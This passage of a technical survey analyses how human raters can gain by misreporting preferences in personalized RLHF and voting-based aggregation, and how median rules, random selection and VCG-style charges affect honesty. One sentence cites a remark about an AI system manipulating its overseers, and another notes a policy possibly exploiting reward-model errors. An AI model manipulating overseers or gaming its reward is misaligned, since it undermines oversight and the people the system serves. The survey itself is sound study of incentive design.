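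The features of real responses are often linked, since a very short answer can't also be very thorough. The argument also fails if there is a penalty for moving away from a reference model, because the size of the median then matters as well as its sign. Suppose the reference model produces a funny and a plain response equally often, $\beta = 1$, and three raters put weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 2 on humor. The system is funny 62% of the time if the middle rater is honest and 88% if she reports 2. Licchavi's unsquared distance penalty also produces a median, and its guarantee likewise depends on treating each weight separately.

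### What the median ignores

A majority vote on each feature doesn't account for how strongly raters feel. If two raters have a weight of −0.1 on humor and one has a weight of 1, the median is −0.1, so the system avoids humor. But the average weight is about 0.27, so maximizing humor would produce higher social welfare.

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove an upper limit on this loss when raters are honest. Leaving out constants, logarithms and a factor for data coverage, the policy's average reward falls short of the best possible by at most

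$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{k}} + k\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

where *d* is the number of features and *n* is the number of comparisons that each rater judges. The left-hand term comes from using the median instead of the average, and the right-hand term comes from estimating the weights. The paper concludes that the method approaches the best policy as both the number of raters and the number of comparisons grow.

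The paper's proof of that conclusion relies on the unstated assumption that the median of raters' weights approaches their average as the number of raters grows. This is true if tastes are spread symmetrically around the average, but not if they are lopsided. If two thirds of a huge population have a weight of −0.1 on humor and one third have a weight of 1, the median stays at −0.1. Recruiting more raters may therefore not help a minority with strong preferences, the group that pluralistic methods are often meant to protect.

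The right-hand term also grows with the number of raters. To keep it constant when moving from 10 raters to 100, the developer would need about 100 times as many comparisons from each rater. The proof may overstate the problem, since it adds up the largest possible error from every rater, but it gives no reason to expect good results from many raters who each judge only a few pairs.

### When the weights come from comparisons

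In practice, the developer must estimate the weights from noisy choices, so a rater can again gain by answering more consistently than her true preferences would lead her to, which lowers the risk that her estimated weight has the wrong sign. Suppose Ana and Ben disagree about humor, so Carla's weight decides the vote, and she mildly prefers funny responses, with a weight of 0.2. If she honestly judges 25 pairs that differ by 1 in humor, there is about a 31% chance that her estimated weight will be negative, as if she disliked humor. With 400 pairs, the chance falls to about 2%.

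Like Park and colleagues' procedure, the method is cautious and so favors raters who look decisive. It chooses the policy that does best under the least favorable medians consistent with the raters' answers.

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that the method is still approximately strategyproof. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, rater *i* can't gain more from misreporting than a constant times

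$$\kappa_i \sqrt{\frac{d + \log(k/\delta)}{n}}$$

Halving this limit takes about four times as many comparisons. The constant grows quickly with the size of the rewards, because a rater who strongly prefers one response almost always picks it, so her choices reveal little about exactly how strong the preference is. In the proof, the constant includes a factor that is about 5 when rewards can't exceed 1 in size and about 150 when they can reach 5.

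The factor $\kappa_i$ measures data coverage. It is larger when the pairs that the rater judged are less representative of the policies that the system could end up with. Suppose that each pair differs by 1 in either brevity or humor and that both features can range from −1 to 1. If half the pairs differ in brevity and half in humor, $\kappa_i$ is 2. If only one pair in a hundred differs in humor, $\kappa_i$ is about 10. The limit on the rater's gain is then five times as high, and the developer would need 25 times as many comparisons to bring the limit back down.

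This guarantee requires good data about every policy, whereas guarantees about a policy's quality usually require it only about the best one. The requirement is stronger because other raters' reports could lead the system to choose any policy, and honesty must be nearly the best choice in every case. Kleine Buening and colleagues note that the requirement is weaker if honesty need only be nearly best when everyone else is honest. The developer chooses the pairs, so a rater can't raise $\kappa_i$ to gain more from lying.

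Raters still have a motive to lie under this method, but it does little harm. A rater's best strategy never reverses the sign of a weight, so the only useful lie is to overstate a real preference. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that the limit on lost welfare still holds if raters do this, since overstating a preference only makes the method more likely to get its sign right.

Because the analysis assumes fixed features, it doesn't cover the lie that Carla told when she and two brevity fans shared one dimension.

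### Drawing one rater's model at random

For each request, the system could also draw a rater at random and respond with a policy trained only on her reward model, instead of seeking one compromise. Voting theorists call this random dictatorship. Carla's report matters only when the system draws her, and then her best report is the honest one because the system uses only her model. She therefore can't gain by lying, whatever anyone else reports.

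This requires the conditions that made honesty safe for a single rater, including a policy that maximizes only the reported reward. In addition, a rater's answers must not affect her chance of being drawn, and the raters' models must not share any jointly trained components.

The drawback is that people mostly get responses chosen to suit someone else. In the bluntness example, Ana wants 0.2, Ben 0.4 and Carla 0.9. If the system draws one of them at random and uses that person's setting, it is on average about 0.31 away from what each of them wants. Always using the median setting, 0.4, reduces this to about 0.23. Raters who would all accept a compromise may never get it, because the system only picks settings that are someone's favorite.

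With *k* raters, each rater's own model answers 1/*k* of the requests, so if no reward is negative, she gets at least 1/*k* of the best reward she could have had. The average across raters is then at least 1/*k* of the best possible social welfare. This matches Kleine Buening and colleagues' upper limit, so no strategyproof method can guarantee more in the worst case.

The method also has practical drawbacks. A user who asks the same question twice may get very different answers, though drawing a rater once per conversation would reduce this. A saboteur among 1,000 raters would control one response in 1,000, and the developer could limit the damage only by banning certain responses for everyone. Each policy would also depend on one person's few answers, whereas the usual remedy for such limited data is to share parameters across raters.

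### Ensembles that match how raters divide

Some proposed systems resemble random drawing. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues train a small, weighted ensemble of reward functions. The ensemble is pairwise calibrated if, for any two responses, the share of the weight on functions that score one response higher equals the share of annotators who prefer it. If 70% of annotators prefer *a* to *b*, functions with 70% of the weight should score *a* higher. Training doesn't require knowing which annotator gave which answer.

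An ensemble can provably be small and still roughly calibrated. A number of functions proportional to $1/\varepsilon$ is enough for an average squared error of $\varepsilon$, however many annotators there are. In practice, the reward models are trained one at a time, each to correct the errors that remain.

One way to use the ensemble is to draw a function at random according to its weight and respond with the policy trained on it. An ensemble with one equally weighted function per annotator would be perfectly calibrated, and this method would then be the same as the random drawing described above. Halpern and colleagues do not analyze annotators who lie, but their definitions imply that smaller ensembles lose the protection against lying.

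Suppose that Ana ranks three responses in the order *x*, *y*, *z*, and Carla ranks them *z*, *y*, *x*. They disagree about every pair, so every pairwise comparison splits 50–50. An ensemble with their two rankings matches these splits, but so does one with the rankings *x*, *z*, *y* and *y*, *z*, *x*. If training happens to produce the second ensemble, the system gives *x* half the time and *y* half the time, and never gives Carla's favorite, *z*.

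Carla can fix this by falsely claiming to prefer *x* to *y*. Both raters then agree on that pair, and the only ensemble that matches the data contains the rankings *x*, *y*, *z* and *z*, *x*, *y*. The system now gives *z* instead of *y* half the time, so she gains.

A different training method would only move the problem to other raters. If training always turned these 50–50 splits into Ana's and Carla's true rankings, it would also assign those rankings to two raters who really rank the responses *x*, *z*, *y* and *y*, *z*, *x*, because their data are identical. The rater who wants *y* would then never get it, and she could gain by a similar lie. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that infinitely many mixtures of preferences can produce the same data. They aim only to match the data, but to keep raters honest, the system must serve each one according to her own ranking.

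One annotator in a large pool changes each split only slightly, so she would usually gain little by misreporting. But Halpern and colleagues also show how to remove functions that disagree unusually often with the population, which could give annotators with rare tastes a reason to seem more ordinary. They also suggest letting users choose the policy that suits them. A user who only chooses has no reason to lie, but the annotators who determine the choices still face the same incentives as raters whose answers form clusters.

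### Juries of reward models

Another approach keeps the raters' models separate and combines their rankings by voting. Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, describes a pipeline for updating AI systems as people's values change. As in Park and colleagues' design, each rater has a short list of weights on a shared component trained on all raters' comparisons. Here that component is a small set of reward functions called bases. For each request, a language model proposes several responses, a jury of per-rater models ranks them, and a voting rule picks the winner. The bases stay frozen when later raters join.

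Voting removes the advantage of one kind of exaggeration. Freedman points out that multiplying all of a juror's weights by the same positive number leaves her ranking of the responses unchanged. Carla would therefore get one ballot, like everybody else, even if she claimed to love rhyme ten times as much as others loved brevity. Answering more consistently than she feels could still help her, but mainly by bringing her estimated ranking closer to her true one.

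Changing the balance between her weights does change her ballot, and the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies to the vote whenever three or more responses can win. Freedman mainly uses instant runoff, which repeatedly eliminates the response with the fewest first places and passes its ballots to the next choice on each. Suppose that nine jurors rank three responses as follows:

| Jurors | Honest ranking |
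|---|---|
| 4 | *a*, *b*, *c* |
| 3 | *c*, *b*, *a* |
| 2 | *b*, *a*, *c* |

The rule eliminates *b*, and *a* wins by 6 to 3. If one of the three jurors who like *c* best ranks *b* first, the first-place counts become 4 for *a*, 3 for *b* and 2 for *c*, and the rule eliminates *c*. Its two ballots pass to *b*, which beats *a* by 5 to 4. The juror who lied gets her second choice instead of her last.

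The pipeline makes such a lie harder to plan than in an ordinary election. A rater answers comparisons once, before anyone knows which requests will arrive or which responses will compete, and the same weights then produce all her ballots. A distortion that helps her on one question may hurt her on the next, so she would need one that helps on average. She also has influence only when the developer selects her for a jury. These protections are inferences from the design, and they don't make the pipeline strategyproof. Freedman's remark that the pipeline may hinder "strategic subversion" is about an AI system that tries to manipulate its overseers, not raters who lie.

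A lie can change the result only when the vote is close. In Freedman's simulations, juries of 30 voted on three questions, with jurors modeled on the values of the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries. Four voting rules all picked the same response in seven of nine cases when the jurors came from one century, but in only one of three cases when the jury mixed centuries. When the mixed jury for the marriage question was drawn at random 200 times, instant runoff's most frequent winner won only 41% of the time. So one changed ballot probably matters more on juries with diverse values, which pluralistic alignment is meant to serve. The jurors all answered honestly, so the experiment shows how sensitive the results are to who votes but not how much a liar could gain.

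If the developer drew one juror at random and returned the top response from that juror's model, later raters would have no reason to distort their rankings, since the bases are frozen. But the system would miss compromise responses that voting could select.

### The Habermas Machine

People have already used a system that holds elections using predicted preferences. The Habermas Machine, from *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024), helps small groups agree on a statement about a political question. Each participant privately writes an opinion, and a language model drafts many candidate statements. A personalized reward model predicts from each opinion how its writer would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combines the predicted rankings. Participants then rank several of the resulting statements themselves, and the same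 rule picks the winner. They write critiques of it, and the process repeats.

*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, an essay on the system, identifies the rule as the Schulze method, which elects any candidate that would beat every other head-to-head and has a procedure for cases where none would. An earlier version of the system combined numerical scores, using formulas that ranged from the average to the score of the most dissatisfied person. The essay warns that such scores may encourage participants to exaggerate how much they like or dislike an option. Kleine Buening and colleagues' two examples use these two kinds of formula and confirm the concern.

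Rankings remove the benefit of exaggerating how strongly one prefers a statement, but participants can still gain by ranking statements falsely. Suppose five people rank three statements. Two rank them *a*, *b*, *c*, one ranks them *c*, *a*, *b*, and one ranks them *c*, *b*, *a*. The fifth prefers *b*, then *a*, then *c*. If everyone is honest, *a* beats each rival by 3 to 2 and wins. If the fifth person moves *a* to the bottom of her ranking, *c* beats *a*, *a* beats *b* and *b* beats *c*, all by 3 to 2. If the system breaks this tie at random, each statement has a one-in-three chance of winning. Lying then raises her expected benefit if she gets nothing from *c* and values *a* less than half as much as *b*.

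Participants can submit such a ranking directly when they vote on the finished statements. They have less control over the predicted rankings, because they must guess how the reward model will interpret their written opinions. But the opinions also shape which statements the language model drafts, so an extreme opinion could shift the whole set of candidates. Participants don't see one another's opinions before they write, which makes a targeted lie difficult. The essay suggests letting participants see and correct the model's predictions, which could improve accuracy but would also show a strategic participant exactly how to change her ballot.

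The critiques may create another motive to misreport. Tessler and colleagues found that minority opinions, held by 29% of a group on average, had a weight of 0.29 in the initial statements and 0.36 in the statements revised after critiques. A participant who already likes the first statement could therefore gain by posing as a dissenter in her critique. Tessler and colleagues did not test this.

In their experiments, which involved 5,734 people in total, participants preferred the machine's statements to human mediators' 56% of the time. The researchers did not examine whether anyone wrote or voted strategically, and they say that fair use requires participants willing to contribute in good faith. The essay reports that the simulated election contributed most to how strongly groups endorsed the statements. Replacing it with a random draw would remove the motive to rank falsely, but it would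 also remove the part of the system that finds common ground.

Nobody has measured how much a rater could gain by lying in any of these three systems. Researchers who train neural networks to run auctions already estimate a similar quantity, which An and Du call regret. They hold the other bidders' reports fixed and search for the false report that would help one bidder most. A developer could do the same for a jury by searching for the weights that most improve a rater's average result over many requests. An and Du warn that a weak search can miss the best lie, so a low estimate may only reflect a poor search.

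## Theory: payments that make honest reports pay

Kleine Buening and colleagues' limit on strategyproof procedures assumes that raters neither make nor receive payments. A developer who can charge raters, or pay some less than others, can use an aggregation rule that serves raters well on average and still make honesty each rater's best choice. The developer does this by charging each rater for the harm her report does to the others.

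### Pooling probabilities

Park and colleagues designed such a charge for developers who want one policy for everybody. In their setup, a rater doesn't just pick the better answer but states a probability for each one, which shows how strongly she prefers it. A pooling rule then combines the raters' statements. If $P_i(a)$ is the probability that rater $i$ gives to answer $a$, the pooled probability of $a$ is proportional to

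$$\Big(\sum_i P_i(a)^{\alpha}\Big)^{1/\alpha}$$

and the developer rescales the results so that they add up to 1. With $\alpha = 1$, this is the ordinary average. As $\alpha$ approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, and as $\alpha$ falls toward minus infinity, it becomes the lowest probability that any rater gives to the answer.

The BTL formula links these probabilities to rewards. If a rater gives one of two answers a probability of 0.6, that answer's reward is about 0.41 higher than the other's. Park and colleagues prove that if all raters' rewards are on a suitable common scale, pooling their probabilities is equivalent to combining their reward functions with a matching formula. The analysis therefore also applies when a developer merges separate reward models into one.

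Their example of manipulation uses the lowest-probability rule. One rater believes the probabilities for two answers are (0.6, 0.4), while all the others believe (0.2, 0.8). If everyone is honest, the lowest probabilities are 0.2 and 0.4, which rescale to (1/3, 2/3). If the first rater instead reports (13/15, 2/15), the lowest probabilities are 0.2 and 2/15, which rescale to (0.6, 0.4), exactly what she believes. To get this result, she claims a reward gap of about 1.87 instead of 0.41. The number of other raters doesn't matter, because the rule uses only the lowest probability for each answer.

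### Charging for harm to others

Park and colleagues adapt the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, which economists developed in the 1960s and 1970s. Suppose that a rater with true opinion $p_i$ suffers a loss $d(p_i, x)$ when the pooled opinion is $x$, where $d$ measures the distance between the two. The developer chooses the $x$ that minimizes the total distance to all the reported opinions, and charges rater $i$

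$$c_i = \sum_{j \ne i} d(P_j, x) \;-\; \min_{y} \sum_{j \ne i} d(P_j, y)$$

The left-hand sum is the other raters' total loss under the chosen opinion. The right-hand sum is the smallest total loss they could have had without her, so the difference is the harm she causes them.

To see why honesty is now a dominant strategy, add her own loss to her charge. If her report leads to the pooled opinion $x$, her total cost is

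$$d(p_i, x) + \sum_{j \ne i} d(P_j, x) \;-\; \min_{y} \sum_{j \ne i} d(P_j, y)$$

She cannot affect the last term, which depends only on the others' reports. The other two terms add up to the total distance from $x$ to her true opinion and everyone else's reported opinions. If she is honest, the developer chooses $x$ to minimize this total, so a lie cannot make it smaller. This holds even if the others lie.

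Suppose three raters assign probabilities of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 to the first answer, and each rater's loss is the squared distance between her probability and the pooled probability $x$. The $x$ that minimizes the total loss is the average, 1/3. The table shows what the third rater would pay under each of three possible reports.

| Third rater's report | Pooled probability | Her distance | Her charge | Total cost |
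|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.200 | 0.160 | 0 | 0.160 |
| 0.6 (honest) | 0.333 | 0.071 | 0.036 | 0.107 |
| 1.0 | 0.467 | 0.018 | 0.142 | 0.160 |

Without the charge, she would report 1.0, because that reduces her loss from 0.071 to 0.018. With the charge, exaggerating leaves her as badly off as hiding her disagreement completely, and she is better off reporting honestly than doing either.

The proof requires the pooling rule to minimize the same distance that raters care about. Park and colleagues identify a suitable distance for each finite $\alpha$. For the geometric mean, they name the KL divergence, but this works only if the developer measures it from the pooled opinion to the rater's opinion, because the reverse direction gives the ordinary average. They give no distance for the lowest-probability rule, which they use in their manipulation example, so their guarantee covers rules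 arbitrarily close to that rule but not the rule itself.

### When the charge misfires

The proof assumes that a rater values money and outcomes on the same scale. Suppose the third rater cares twice as much about the pooled opinion as the formula assumes, or is rich enough that a dollar matters half as much to her. Her best report is then 0.8, which gives her a total loss of 0.160, compared with 0.178 if she reports honestly. A rater who cares half as much as the formula assumes should report 0.44 to reduce her charge. The developer could correct for this by asking raters how strongly they feel, but the probabilities in this design don't capture that information.

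Her loss must also be the squared distance between her opinion and the pooled one. If it is the plain distance, her best report is 0.95. The formula also measures loss separately for each question, while raters experience the trained system. Park and colleagues use the pooled opinion to draw a winning answer for each question, then adjust the policy to favor those winners. The policy also generalizes to questions nobody rated, so a rater may care about effects that the charge leaves out.

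The charge could be harmful for paid annotators who don't care about the result, because it gives them a reason to lie. An annotator can avoid the charge by reporting whatever the others would have agreed on without her, which is 0.2 in the example, so the developer would be paying her to guess the majority view.

Park and colleagues acknowledge that most RLHF systems don't charge raters. They suggest that a government could collect the charge as a tax, or that a large AI company could deduct it from raters' pay. Paying every rater the same flat fee would not affect anyone's incentives, so the company could subtract each rater's charge from that fee. But raters who disagree with the majority would earn less. In the example, the third rater's charge is four times that of either of the other two. The company can't use her charge to compensate the other two, because they would then have a reason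 to change their own reports to increase it.

Honest reporting is also no longer guaranteed to be best if one person controls several accounts. If the third rater opens a second account and reports 0.6 from both, the pooled probability rises to 0.4. Her loss and two charges total about 0.067, compared with 0.107 for one honest account. Two raters can gain by working together. If two raters believe 0.6 and one believes 0.2, the loss and charge for each of the two total about 0.027 when both are honest and 0.020 when both report 0.8. Each rater's exaggeration makes the other's influence look less harmful, which lowers the other's charge.

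### Groups that report their size

Sun and colleagues study a company that sells fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, to several groups at once. The groups might be departments of one firm or hospitals in one city, which have similar needs but different priorities. Group $i$ reports a reward function and the number of its members, $w_i$. The company then trains one policy $\pi$ to maximize

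$$\sum_i w_i\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r_i] \;-\; D(\pi, \pi_0)$$

where $D$ is a penalty for moving away from the initial model $\pi_0$, such as the KL divergence multiplied by $\beta$. Groups can now lie about their size as well as their preferences.

As the single-rater section explained, if there is no charge, a group that gives even its least favorite response a positive reward can gain by understating that reward. Sun and colleagues prove that a group whose least favorite response already has a reward of 0 can usually gain by misstating the reward of another response. When the penalty is the KL divergence and every group's highest reward is 1, honesty is not optimal for a group that gives some response a reward strictly between 0 and 1 that differs from its average reward under the honest policy. The group can gain by overstating that reward if it is above the average, or understating it if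 it is below. A group whose rewards are all 0 or 1 gains nothing by misstating them, but it still gains by overstating its size.

Suppose the initial model gives two responses equally often, $\beta = 1$, and two groups have opposite favorites, with each member getting a reward of 1 from their favorite and 0 from the other response. If the first group has two members and the second has three, the trained policy gives the first group's favorite 27% of the time. If the first group claims to have four members, this rises to 73%, and the total expected reward of its two real members rises from 0.54 to 1.46.

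The VCG charge needs a small change to work here, because the company maximizes the groups' total reward minus a penalty. Sun and colleagues include the penalty when they calculate the harm. Write $W_{-i}(\pi)$ for the other groups' total reward minus the penalty, and $\pi_{-i}$ for the policy that the company would train without group $i$. Then group $i$ pays

$$W_{-i}(\pi_{-i}) - W_{-i}(\pi)$$

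The initial model again counts as an extra participant, so the group also pays for moving the policy away from it. In the example, the first group pays 0.27 if it is honest, for a net gain of 0.26. If it claims four members, it pays 1.66, for a net loss of 0.20. An honest group never does worse than it would by staying out and using the model the others paid for, which would be worth only 0.09 to the first group.

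With a KL penalty, the charge equals $\beta$ times the KL divergence of the final policy from the policy that the other groups would have obtained without this group. Huang and Kannan's payment has the same form. In the earlier example with one participant, the comparison was with the default outcome instead.

Sun and colleagues also consider errors in the reward models. If the models used in training differ from the groups' reports by at most $\varepsilon$ for every response, a group with $w$ members can gain at most $2w\varepsilon$ by misreporting. With rewards between 0 and 1, an error of at most 0.05 limits the gain to a tenth of the highest reward the group could receive. They assume that groups report complete reward functions and leave open the case where groups provide only comparisons.

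### How much choice the company has over charges

Sun and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, any other charge that makes honest reporting a dominant strategy differs from theirs only by an amount that doesn't depend on the group's own report. For example, such a charge could add a fixed fee or subtract a discount based on other groups' reports.

Suppose first that everyone knows the groups' sizes and the groups report only rewards. For any two reports, a group with either set of preferences must prefer to be honest, so the difference between the two charges can't be larger than what either group would gain by switching. The closer the reports are, the more tightly these limits fix the difference. Since a group's reward function can change gradually into any other, adding up the small differences along the way determines the difference between any two charges.

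Group sizes complicate the argument because they are whole numbers and can't change gradually. However, a group that likes every response equally has no effect on the trained policy, whatever size it claims. Its charge must therefore be the same for every size, since otherwise it would claim the size with the lowest charge. This links the charges for different sizes. The argument also requires the trained policy to change gradually when reports do, which the paper proves for the KL divergence and for another common penalty, the chi-squared divergence.

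If the company never pays the groups, this is the lowest charge that makes honest reporting a dominant strategy. A company that wants honest reports under this objective therefore has little freedom to design a cheaper scheme, but it can pay raters a fixed amount to offset what they owe.

### Objectives that no charge can fix

The charge works because a group's own reward, plus the others' rewards minus the penalty, adds up to the company's objective. Sun and colleagues note that the charge doesn't work for objectives that are not sums, such as the worst-off group's reward in MaxMin-RLHF.

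For MaxMin, a different charge may not help either. Suppose the system chooses between responses *a* and *b*, and Carla's rewards for them are 0.5 and 0.6. If Ana's rewards are 0.2 and 0.1, she is worse off than Carla under both responses, so the system chooses *a*, Ana's favorite. If Ana's rewards are 1.0 and 0.7, Carla is worse off under both, so the system chooses *b*, Carla's favorite.

No charges can make both versions of Ana report honestly. The first version gains 0.1 by getting *a* instead of *b*, so the charge for *a* can exceed the charge for *b* by at most 0.1. The second would gain 0.3 by pretending to be the first and getting *a*, so the charge for *a* must exceed the charge for *b* by at least 0.3. The rule gives Ana her favorite only when she cares less about the difference, but any extra charge for *a* that deters the version who cares more also deters the version who cares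 less. A fixed common scale for rewards would rule out this example, but it would also remove the information about who is worst off.

### When the best policy is hard to find

Calculating the charges takes one extra training run per group, because the company must know what it would have trained without that group. If each of a thousand raters is her own group, that means a thousand extra runs. Sun and colleagues suggest two shortcuts. The company can compare the final policy with versions saved during the main training run. This requires no extra training, but it no longer strictly guarantees honesty because the saved versions depend on the group's own report. Alternatively, the company can train without the group and stop early. This preserves the incentive to be honest because the group can't influence that run, but the resulting charge may be negative.

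They tested the charge on Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, using harmlessness and humor as competing goals in one task, and faithfulness and general quality in a summarization task. They trained one model for each goal, blended the two in various proportions, and chose the best blend, rather than searching all possible policies. A group could exaggerate its size or subtract some of the other group's preferences from its own, much as Ana claimed to dislike humor. Both lies increased the group's reward, but they increased the charge by more, so honesty was best in every case. The experiments used simulated groups and covered only these two kinds of lie.

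A company that chooses from a limited set of policies can find the best one exactly. This is an advantage because, as Soumalias, Curry and Seuken (2024) point out in *Truthful Aggregation of LLMs with an Application to Online Advertising*, the VCG guarantee fails if the company only approximates the best policy. A participant might then lie to steer the company toward a better one. The paper proposes a mechanism called MOSAIC for advertisers who pay to influence a chatbot's reply, such as a music school and an instrument shop that both want a mention when a user asks how to learn an instrument online.

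A language model first writes a list of candidate replies. Each advertiser reports how much it values each one, and the system draws a reply at random, giving higher probability to replies that the advertisers value and that the original chatbot would be likely to write. The charges follow a method that the economist Jean-Charles Rochet published in 1987, and reporting honestly is a dominant strategy however short the list is. With the recommended adjustment, an advertiser's charge equals the penalty weight times the KL divergence between the reply probabilities with and without that advertiser. This is the same principle as Sun and colleagues' charge, applied to a list of replies instead of to every policy the company could train.

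In 1,250 simulated runs with two advertisers each, a list of 20 replies nearly matched the estimated performance of a fully trained model. The list had to come from a model that had read a short description of each advertiser, because the original chatbot rarely mentions brands. Advertisers supply these descriptions, and the guarantee of honesty doesn't cover how the list is made. An advertiser could therefore gain by writing a misleading description, so Soumalias and colleagues say that descriptions should be factual and easy to verify.

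A developer could use the same method to replace the vote in Freedman's juries, where per-rater models also judge a short list of responses. The developer would have to charge raters for each request, long after they gave their answers, and the per-rater models would still share a jointly trained component.

### Charging for the shared representation

None of these three schemes covers a shared representation. Park and colleagues' scheme starts from raters' stated opinions, and the other two start from reward functions that participants report directly. But the same principle could extend to the shared parts of a personalized system, at least in simple cases.

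In the earlier example with one shared dimension, Ana and Ben care about brevity and Carla about humor. The developer chooses the direction that misses the least of the raters' reported tastes, measured by total squared length. If Carla is honest, the shared direction is brevity. She loses 1 and pays nothing, because the others would have chosen brevity anyway. If she reports a weight of 1.5 on humor, the direction changes to humor and her loss falls to 0, but she pays 2 for the harm to Ana and Ben. She does better by being honest, since her total is then 1 instead of 2.

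The charge also works in the clustering example with tastes of −1, −1, 0 and 1.1. If the rater at 0 is honest, she is a distance of 1 from her model and pays nothing. If she reports 0.2, the distance falls to 0.65, but she pays 0.45 for the harm to the rater at 1.1, so her total rises from 1 to 1.10.

Both examples assume that the developer minimizes exactly what the raters lose and always finds the best solution. Real training instead maximizes the probability of the recorded choices, not the reward that raters get from their policies. It also adjusts a large neural network step by step, with no guarantee of reaching the best representation. One rater's effect on that network would probably be smaller than the random variation between training runs, so the developer couldn't measure her charge reliably even after paying for a run without her.

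The charge would also leave out the losses of most people affected, because they would join after the developer freezes the representation and so would have made no reports. If Carla were one of these later users, Ana and Ben could choose a representation with no humor in it and owe nothing for her loss.

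## Experiments on models: how well per-rater models serve their raters

A rater in a personalized system has a reason to answer honestly only if honest answers get her a model that suits her. Researchers usually measure how well a reward model suits a rater by holding back some of her comparisons from training and counting how often the model gives the higher score to the response she chose. Random guessing would give 50% accuracy.

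Accuracy at predicting a rater's choices is an imperfect measure because people are not fully predictable. If the true reward gap between two responses is 1 for a rater, even a perfect model of her would predict her choice only about 73% of the time. If she exaggerates and chooses the better response 95% of the time, a model fitted to her answers can reach 95% accuracy. Misreporting can therefore raise measured accuracy even though the model describes her less well.

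### Guessing what a particular person wants

Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, tested whether reward models can recognize the answer that suits a particular person. They used 2,830 questions, each asked by a different user, from a dataset that also records the user's earlier questions and about five criteria that a good answer should meet. Gemini 3 Flash, a Google language model, wrote two answers to each question, one that met the criteria and one that deliberately avoided them.

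Five annotators scored every answer from 1 to 5. On meeting the user's criteria, preferred answers averaged 4.84 to 4.93, depending on the topic, and rejected answers averaged 1.44 to 1.49. On factual accuracy, relevance and helpfulness, preferred answers averaged at least 4.89 and rejected answers 4.30 to 4.72. The rejected answers were therefore good but slightly worse on these three measures, which may have made the test a little easier. The annotators judged the answers against written criteria, and the people who had asked the questions took no part.

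The researchers tested 22 reward models, including commercial language models from late 2025 and early 2026. The table gives the accuracy of some of them, in percent.

| Reward model | Arts and entertainment | Lifestyle | Society and culture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.4 | 75.9 | 75.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 67.3 | 70.7 | 73.6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 65.5 | 70.9 | 66.8 |
| InternLM2 7B, an openly available reward model | 66.0 | 71.7 | 75.0 |
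| PAL, a personalization method | 48.8 | 49.3 | 51.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, given the user's criteria | 97.8 | 99.1 | 98.6 |

Most models beat chance without seeing the user's history because personal criteria overlap with generally good advice. For example, one user's criteria included communicating with a supervisor, which most people would recommend. Adding the raw history to the prompt lowered accuracy. Ma and colleagues did better by training a separate model to infer the criteria from the history and passing its guesses to the reward model.

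Each user supplied only one question, so no model could learn from that user's own comparisons. The researchers therefore replaced PAL's per-rater weights with a network that predicts them from a description of the user. As a result, the benchmark shows how well a model predicts the tastes of a user whose comparisons it has not seen, not how closely a per-rater model follows its rater's comparisons. The last row of the table suggests that a person who could state her criteria directly would have less need to distort her comparisons. But Gemini 3 Flash also wrote the answers from those criteria, so other answers might be harder to judge.

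An accurate reward model also doesn't guarantee a good policy. Ma and colleagues used six of the reward models to train a small language model, and another model scored how well its answers met the users' criteria. The average score was about 0.14 out of 1 before training. Training with the 20-billion-parameter InternLM2 reward model, which had 63% to 67% accuracy, lowered it to about 0.08. Training with the 1.8-billion-parameter version, the least accurate of the six, raised it to 0.33. There was no penalty for moving away from the starting model, which may have let the policy exploit errors in the reward models.

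They conclude that their benchmark predicts how well a reward model will guide a policy. It predicted this better than two earlier benchmarks, but across six models the rank correlation between accuracy and the trained policy's score was only 0.37. A rater whose reward model predicts her choices well could still get a system that serves her badly.

### Per-rater weights on shared reward functions

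*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) tested the design that Freedman's juries later used. Each rater has her own weights on a few jointly trained reward functions, which stay frozen when new raters join. The table gives percent accuracy on held-out comparisons, with raters from the joint training before the slash and new raters after it.

| Data | Raters, joint training / new | Comparisons per rater | One pooled model | Per-rater weights |
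|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, conversations with chatbots | 643 / 643 | about 4 / 4 | 64.0 / 61.0 | 71.0 / 71.0 |
| Summaries of Reddit posts | 20 / 20 | 100 / 50 | 60.0 / 60.0 | 65.0 / 66.2 |
| Summaries of Reddit posts | 20 / 20 | 150 / 50 | 63.2 / 64.3 | 66.2 / 66.7 |
| Simulated users, very diverse | 1,000 / 1,000 | 45 / 9 | 86.3 / 86.4 | 94.3 / 93.3 |
| Simulated users, similar tastes | 1,000 / 1,000 | 45 / 9 | 93.2 / 93.1 | 96.0 / 96.1 |

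Per-rater weights beat the pooled model in every test, and the advantage was larger when the simulated users differed more. On the Reddit summaries, training jointly on more data from each rater cut the advantage from about 5.6 points to 2.8, because the pooled model improved faster.

On PRISM, two older personalization methods, PAL and VPL, were less accurate for new raters than the pooled model. PAL scored 59.0% and VPL 58.2%, against 61.0% for the pooled model, although PAL was almost as accurate as LoRe for raters in the joint training. A new user of either method would have done better by withholding her answers and taking the pooled model, so both fail a condition like Suriyakumar and colleagues' rationality. Bose and colleagues also found that these methods barely improved as new raters gave more answers, whereas LoRe improved steadily. If a rater's model hardly changes with her answers,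 she gains little from answering carefully.

LoRe's training rule also affects how much a rater could gain by lying. It averages each rater's errors over her own comparisons, so a volunteer who answers ten times as many pairs has no more influence on the shared functions. It also requires each rater's weights to be non-negative and sum to 1, so Carla can't increase her weights without limit, and Ana can't claim to hate humor unless one of the shared functions already penalizes it. These limits also prevent some honest reports, and Freedman dropped the ban on negative weights so that jurors could oppose what others valued.

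### Raters with unusual tastes

Average accuracy can hide poor results for the people with the strongest motive to misreport. In LoRe's most diverse simulation, each of the 1,000 users closely follows one of ten existing reward models. The procedure favors none of the ten, so about 100 users follow each. The simulation therefore includes no one like Carla, whose taste almost no one shares.

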